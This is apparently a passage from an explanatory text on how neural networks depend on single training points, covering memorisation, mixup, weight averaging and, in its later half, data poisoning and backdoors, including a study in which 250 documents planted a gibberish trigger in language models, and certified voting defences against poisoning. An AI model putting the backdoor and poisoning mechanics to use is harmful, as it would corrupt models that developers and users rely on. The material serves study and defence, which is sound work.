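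A single example doesn't show whether it represents a useful subgroup, a one-off or a labelling mistake, but memorising it can still be right. If 20 per cent of the isolated examples had wrong labels, memorising them all would make the learner right about 80 per cent of the inputs in the second row, far better than 10 per cent. Memorising helps whenever the label is more likely to be right than the prediction it replaces. It doesn't help with a mislabelled image in the middle of a dense cluster, because the image's neighbours already give a better prediction.

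Feldman and Zhang measured these effects in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, also from 2020. They defined the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a network classifies it correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70 per cent of the data and compared those that had seen an example with those that hadn't, because removing one example at a time would have taken far too many training runs. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training example affected accuracy on each test example.

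"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" identified 964 CIFAR-100 training images, about 2 per cent of the training set, that networks memorised and that strongly affected the prediction on at least one test image. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random images.

That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of memorisation, because Feldman and Zhang chose the 964 images by their effect on the same test set. Many of the strongest pairs were also near-duplicates, and new images in practice may not have such close matches in the training set. But when they removed images chosen only for memorisation, without looking at the test set, accuracy also fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

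They then retrained only the output layer, on features from a network that had seen all the images, and almost all the memorisation disappeared. As with the hairless cat, the dependence on single images seems to come mostly from the feature extractor.

### Same movement, opposite effects

The two sides of the evidence fit together if overfitting is a matter of what the influential points reveal about new data. In the earlier example on a line, an extra A point at 5.5 moved the maximum-margin boundary from 5.0 to 5.8. With 0.8 per cent of new inputs in between, the move changes the error by

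0.8% × (1 − 2a)

where a is the share of those inputs that really belong to A. If a is 0.9, the error falls by 0.64 percentage points, and the boundary was right to follow the single point. If a is 0.1, because the point was mislabelled or a freak, the error rises by the same amount. The boundary depends on the point equally in both cases, and only the second is overfitting.

Determining whether this dependence is overfitting requires comparing the error on new data with and without the influential training points. The new data should preferably lie near those points, because an average over the whole test set can hide local increases in error, like those in Gamba and colleagues' 20 corrupted classes. Neither data support nor how far the boundary moves can distinguish overfitting from useful dependence.

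### Training on the space between classes

If too few points determine the boundary, one remedy is to add training signal in the gap. Mixup does this by training on weighted averages of two examples and their labels. With A points at 2 and B points at 8, an equal mixture falls at 5 and has the label "half A, half B". The predicted probability then has to change gradually across the gap. An extra A point at 5.5 has much less effect than in ordinary training, because only one in 51 mixtures of an A and a B includes it.

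Manifold mixup averages feature vectors at a randomly chosen layer instead of averaging pixels. Verma, Lamb and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The test error was 4.8 per cent with ordinary training, 3.8 per cent with mixup and 3.0 per cent with manifold mixup. The improvement could come from better features as easily as from a boundary that depends less on single training points.

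A measurement by Somepalli and colleagues suggests that mixup doesn't move the boundary very much. Adding mixup made about as much difference as changing the random seed. On planes through training images, a ResNet-18 trained with mixup and one trained without it made the same prediction at 77 per cent of the points, while two ordinary ResNet-18s that differed only in their seed agreed at 84 per cent. Vision transformers trained with and without mixup agreed at 81 per cent, and those that differed only in their seed agreed at 75 per cent.

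Mixup can also create wrong labels. If class A has clusters at 0 and 10 and class B has one at 5, an equal mixture of points from the two A clusters is labelled A but falls in the middle of B. Guo, Mao and Zhang described this problem in 2019 and called it manifold intrusion. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that training with mixup for too long can make test accuracy fall again, and attributed this to noise in the mixed labels. If Feldman is right, mixup may have another drawback, since anything that weakens the effect of isolated examples also weakens the effect of useful examples from rare subgroups.

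Oyen and colleagues compared mixup with CleanLab, a method that tries to find and remove mislabelled examples. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images when the labelling errors depended on the image.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-10, CleanLab | CIFAR-100, mixup | CIFAR-100, CleanLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.9% | 88.5% | 62.7% | 52.8% |
| 40% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 50.3% | 36.4% |
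| 60% | 53.6% | 56.9% | 29.9% | 14.6% |

On CIFAR-10, limiting the effect of every example worked slightly better when few labels were wrong, and removing suspicious examples worked better when many were. On CIFAR-100, mixup was much better regardless of how many labels were wrong. Oyen and colleagues suggest that CleanLab has trouble there because a network with low accuracy can't reliably identify wrong labels.

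### Thicker boundaries

In 2020, Yaoqing Yang, Khanna and colleagues proposed measuring the thickness of a boundary. They follow a line from an image in one class towards another class and measure how much of it has a difference between the two classes' probabilities within a chosen range, such as 0 to 0.75. If the difference between the two classes' logits grows by 1 per unit of distance, this stretch is 1.95 units long. Doubling all the weights and offsets in the output layer halves it to 0.97 without moving the boundary.

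Thickness describes how abruptly the prediction changes, so a thick boundary can still be in the wrong place. Yang, Khanna and colleagues found that mixup makes boundaries thicker. A variant that also mixes images with random noise thickened them further and made networks more resistant to attacks and image corruptions, but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

### Averaging and flatter solutions

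Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the variation in the boundary's position that comes from the random seed. Suppose the position varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 because of the seed and 0.2 because of the training sample. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.36 for one network. For the average of ten networks trained on the same sample, it is √(0.009 + 0.04) = 0.22. More networks can't bring it below 0.2, and each one adds computation to training and prediction.

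Another method, which takes less computation, averages a single network's weights from different times late in training. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as stochastic weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of VGG-16 from 72.6 to 74.3 per cent with 50 per cent more training, and predictions took no more computation than before.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the training loss much. It about doubles the computation per training step. Wilson notes that such flat solutions tend to have wider boundaries and shorter descriptions, although flatness alone doesn't guarantee good predictions. In experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, SAM raised the agreement between ResNet-18s with different seeds from 84 to 87 per cent and their test accuracy from 95.3 to 95.7 per cent. For the vision transformer,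 agreement stayed at 75 per cent and accuracy fell from 75.5 to 74.7 per cent. For MLP-Mixer, another network design, agreement rose from 67 to 68 per cent but accuracy hardly changed, so a more repeatable boundary isn't necessarily more accurate.

Repeatability across seeds is also a poor measure of dependence on the training data. If ten networks have all fitted the same mislabelled image, they can all make the same wrong predictions in the region around it.

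## Deliberately placed training points and guarantees against them

In data poisoning, someone adds or alters training examples to change what a model learns. A few such points can do far more harm than accidental labelling errors, because the person who places them can also choose which inputs to submit later.

In the earlier example on a line, an attacker could place the extra A point at 5.5, and the model would then classify every input the attacker submitted at 5.4 as A. A developer who checked average accuracy would probably not notice, because so few ordinary inputs fall there.

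Many poisoning attacks are designed to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

### Directions that clean data leave unused

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when a backdoor is possible. Its model has two classes and a learner that picks a classifier with no training errors. The attacker takes examples of one class, changes them in a way that doesn't affect their true class, gives them the other label and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if the resulting classifier mislabels most new inputs that contain the same change but stays accurate on inputs without it.

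The simplest case is a linear classifier with more features than the data use. Suppose z has two entries and z₂ is 0 for all clean data. Class A has values of z₁ from −3 to −1, and class B has values from 1 to 3. The classifier predicts B if w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is positive, so any positive w₁ classifies the clean data correctly, whatever w₂ is. An attacker then adds some A inputs with z₂ = 10 and the label B. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 fit the whole training set, but they give every A input with z₂ = 10 a score between 7 and 9, so the classifier predicts B. Predictions on clean inputs don't change, because z₂ is 0 there.

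The influence formula shows why more clean data doesn't help. For clean points, every entry of the gradient and the curvature that involves z₂ is zero. A million clean points therefore neither pull on w₂ nor resist a change in it. Manoj and Blum proved that the attacker needs at most a number of poisoned points proportional to

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attempt fails, and V measures how flexible the classifier is (for a linear one, roughly the number of features). The number of clean points doesn't appear, so the attack still works even if the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the clean data grow.

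This depends on the learner fitting every training point. If the learner instead minimises the average penalty plus (λ/2)‖w‖², m poisoned points with z₂ = 10 can raise w₂ to at most 10m/(nλ), where n is the size of the training set. For a fixed λ, this limit is proportional to the poisoned share m/n.

For other kinds of classifier, Manoj and Blum define a memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate regions, all outside the clean data, that the classifier could label in any combination while still getting the clean data right. They proved that a backdoor of the kind they define is possible if this capacity is at least one for the changes open to the attacker, and impossible if it is zero. Three of their examples show what the capacity depends on:

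- **Unused directions.** If the data occupy s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s.
- **No unused directions.** If the data fill a convex region that contains every possible input, a linear classifier through the origin has a capacity of zero, because any other boundary would misclassify some clean data.
- **Too much flexibility.** Suppose the data fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the learner may switch labels more often than the true rule does. Every two spare switches are enough to cut out one extra region, so the capacity is positive even though the data leave no gap.

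Trained image networks probably resemble the first example. After complete neural collapse, the training features of ten classes lie at ten points, which span at most 10 of the 512 feature dimensions in a ResNet-18 and leave at least 502 unused. These figures are only a rough guide, since the features of new images don't collapse completely and poisoned images also change the feature extractor.

Manoj and Blum also found a partial remedy. If the attacker's possible changes are known, the learner can look for a classifier that gives the right label under all of them. When enough training points are poisoned, this classifier's training loss stays high, because the same altered input should have two different labels. In a trial on handwritten digits, this loss rose with the share of poisoned points.

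### Number and share in language models

Language models show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

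*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Across 161 runs, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset.

A rare phrase plausibly corresponds to an unused direction, since ordinary text contains almost nothing that contradicts what the model learns about the phrase. But Souly and colleagues didn't measure feature space. In a smaller experiment, they also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. If clean text had no component in the relevant direction, only regularisation could have weakened the backdoor.

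### Unlabelled points that join two clusters

Semi-supervised learning is also vulnerable through its unlabelled data, which determine which regions look dense. Added points can connect two clusters so that the method treats them as one, and pseudo-labelling then spreads the label of one cluster to the other.

Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) found that an attacker could succeed by controlling 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data. Comparable attacks on supervised learning that used correct-looking labels needed 1 per cent of the labelled data. Existing defences were poorly suited to attacks on unlabelled data. Checking labels, for example, does not help because the poisoned points have none.

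Here the sparse gap between classes is the weak spot, because the method treats an empty gap as evidence of a border and relatively few points can make the gap look occupied.

### Whether the gap is the weak spot in general

The evidence for supervised learning is mixed. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report that a relabelled point between clusters shifts a model's parameters about ten times as much as a point of equal length inside a cluster. They don't include a table of the measurements behind this ratio, and their proof assumes a linear output layer and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

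The ratio is unlikely to be universal. In the earlier logistic regression example, a point in the gap moved the boundary only slightly further than a mislabelled point inside a cluster when regularisation was weak, but less far when it was strong.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, describes a different mechanism, in which poisoned points succeed by forming a tight group of their own. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a score for an input from its similarity to each training point and is an exact model of certain very wide neural networks. If m poisoned points with label y lie close together, they change the score of a triggered input by

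k₀ y m / (c + km)

where k₀ is the similarity between the input and the group, k is the similarity of the group's members to one another, and c is nλ. With k₀, k and y all equal to 1 and c = 10, one point changes the score by 0.09, ten points by 0.50 and a hundred by 0.91. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off. Nothing in the formula refers to the boundary between the clean classes. It does assume that clean points have almost no effect on the triggered input.

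Granziol then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the images poisoned. Triggered images from the other nine classes ended up in a compact region of feature space near the attacker's target class. This is what neural collapse would lead us to expect. The poisoned images were therefore not sitting in the gap. The feature extractor had carried them across it. (The evidence comes from two-dimensional projections, and Granziol didn't quantify how far the real networks depart from the theory.)

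The two accounts are compatible, since different attacks may work in different ways. In both, few clean points are placed where they can counteract the poisoned ones. This is true of the gap between two clusters, but also of an unused direction or a rare trigger, neither of which has to lie between classes. The gap has no special role in accidental errors either, since Oyen and colleagues found that wrong labels did the most harm far from the boundary. So the evidence better supports the claim that places without clean data are vulnerable than the narrower claim about the space between classes.

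### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

A defence that works wherever the poisoned points lie doesn't need to settle this question. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed one that limits how many models a training example can affect:

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
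2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in a fixed order.
3. Have all k models classify the new input, and predict the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The number in the first step depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example can't move any other to a different part. The second step ensures that each model depends only on the contents of its part. One insertion or removal therefore changes one model and at most one vote. Ordinary model averaging has no such guarantee, because every network trains on the same examples and a single poisoned point can affect them all.

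Suppose that 50 models vote 35 to 15 for "cat" over "dog". The worst that one change can do is turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which cuts the lead by two. After nine changes, "cat" still wins by at least 26 to 24. A tenth change could produce a 25–25 tie, and the order of the list would then decide. So no nine insertions or removals can alter the prediction, and if ties go to "cat", no ten can. In general, the number of harmless changes is

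(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and its strongest rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This number is the prediction's certificate. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. A certificate of nine therefore covers four altered images.

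The proof assumes that a single example can make a model predict anything, and it needs no assumption about density, margins or the attacker's method. If the training set may already contain up to nine inserted points, the 35–15 vote also shows that the prediction would have been the same without them. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee covers backdoors too, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee doesn't mean that the prediction is correct, since a 50–0 vote for the wrong class also has a certificate of at least 24.

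### What the guarantee costs

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, and accuracy suffers. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10:

| Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

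The last column counts only correct predictions, so it has no entry for 1,000 models, which get fewer than half of the images right. Ilyas and colleagues' networks, trained on all 50,000 images, reached 93 per cent. A guarantee against nine changes, or 0.018 per cent of the training set, thus lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The defence loses much less accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With 1,200 models, the vote was right for 95.9 per cent of test images, and the predictions for half of the images were certified to withstand 448 changes to the training set. The protection depends largely on how many examples each model needs, and a model can learn to recognise digits reasonably well from only a few. If each model needs s examples, N examples are enough for N/s models, and the certificate can't exceed about half that number of changes. *Lethal Dose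 Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this is close to the limit for any defence. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

The median certificate of nine is also much smaller than the median data support of about 250 images that Ilyas and colleagues estimated. But their figure is an upper limit for an ordinary network, whereas nine is a guaranteed minimum for a less accurate ensemble, and the guarantee also covers insertions.

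Protection reduces accuracy far less if an attacker can change only labels. The attacker then cannot affect a feature extractor trained on all the images without labels, so only the labels need to be split. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version for this case reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for half of the test images its guarantee held against 392 changed labels. Most of the loss of accuracy in the table therefore seems to come from having to learn features from so few images.

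### Newer certificates

Later work tries to get more protection from each model. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a fixed pattern that improves the certificates. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one changed label can overturn a whole model. They calculate how many changed labels each model withstands, then find the fewest changes that could overturn the vote. If ten models vote 7 to 3 and each of the seven withstands 19 changed labels, an attacker needs at least 40 changes to force even a tie, whereas the standard method would have to assume that two are enough.

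On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised models, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 with different models, so the improvement is in needing only a hundredth as many models.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single, infinitely wide network trained on all the labels. It is equivalent to an SVM, and if the constant C is small enough, every training point gets the same weight. For two classes with labels 1 and −1, the prediction is then the sign of

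Σ yᵢ Q(xᵢ, x)

where Q measures the similarity between a training point and the input. Every training point has a say, in contrast to a maximum-margin boundary that rests on a few support vectors. Some predictions on CIFAR-10 remained certified against 1,000 changed labels, or 2 per cent of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's ensemble certified none beyond 500. A C this small can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and for networks of finite width the certificate is only approximate.

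Other recent methods reduce the need for data or avoid splitting it:

- **Pretrained features.** *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples. On CIFAR-FS, an image dataset for this task, 96 per cent of predictions were correct and certified against three poisoned examples.
- **Pseudo-labels.** *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to Cora-ML, a network of research papers. With 100 parts, accuracy fell to just over 20 per cent. Methods that add pseudo-labels to the training data brought it back to between 70 and 80 per cent.
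- **Noise during training.** *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from training methods that limit and blur the effect of each example. These can cover changes to the training data and to the test input at the same time.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended voting to language models. Its certificates cover attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer, which is harder to cause than just any wrong answer. In the 35–15 vote, for example, "ship" has no votes, so an attacker who wants it to win has to change the votes of 18 models, instead of the 10 or 11 needed to make any wrong answer win.

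In one experiment, 500 copies of a language model with a billion parameters were each fine-tuned on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request, and the copies then voted on the choice. For the median test request, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the 50,000 examples to produce a specific wrong choice. The vote was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the guaranteed minimum for the median request fell to 163 changes.

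Voting can also help against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of a dataset of human preferences and trained 20 models on separate parts of it. In the worst case they tested, the attack succeeded 49 per cent of the time against a single model and 6 per cent against the 20 models' vote.

These guarantees cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in its pretraining data, like those Souly and colleagues studied, could affect every vote. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean pretraining hundreds of separate models, each on a small fraction of the text.
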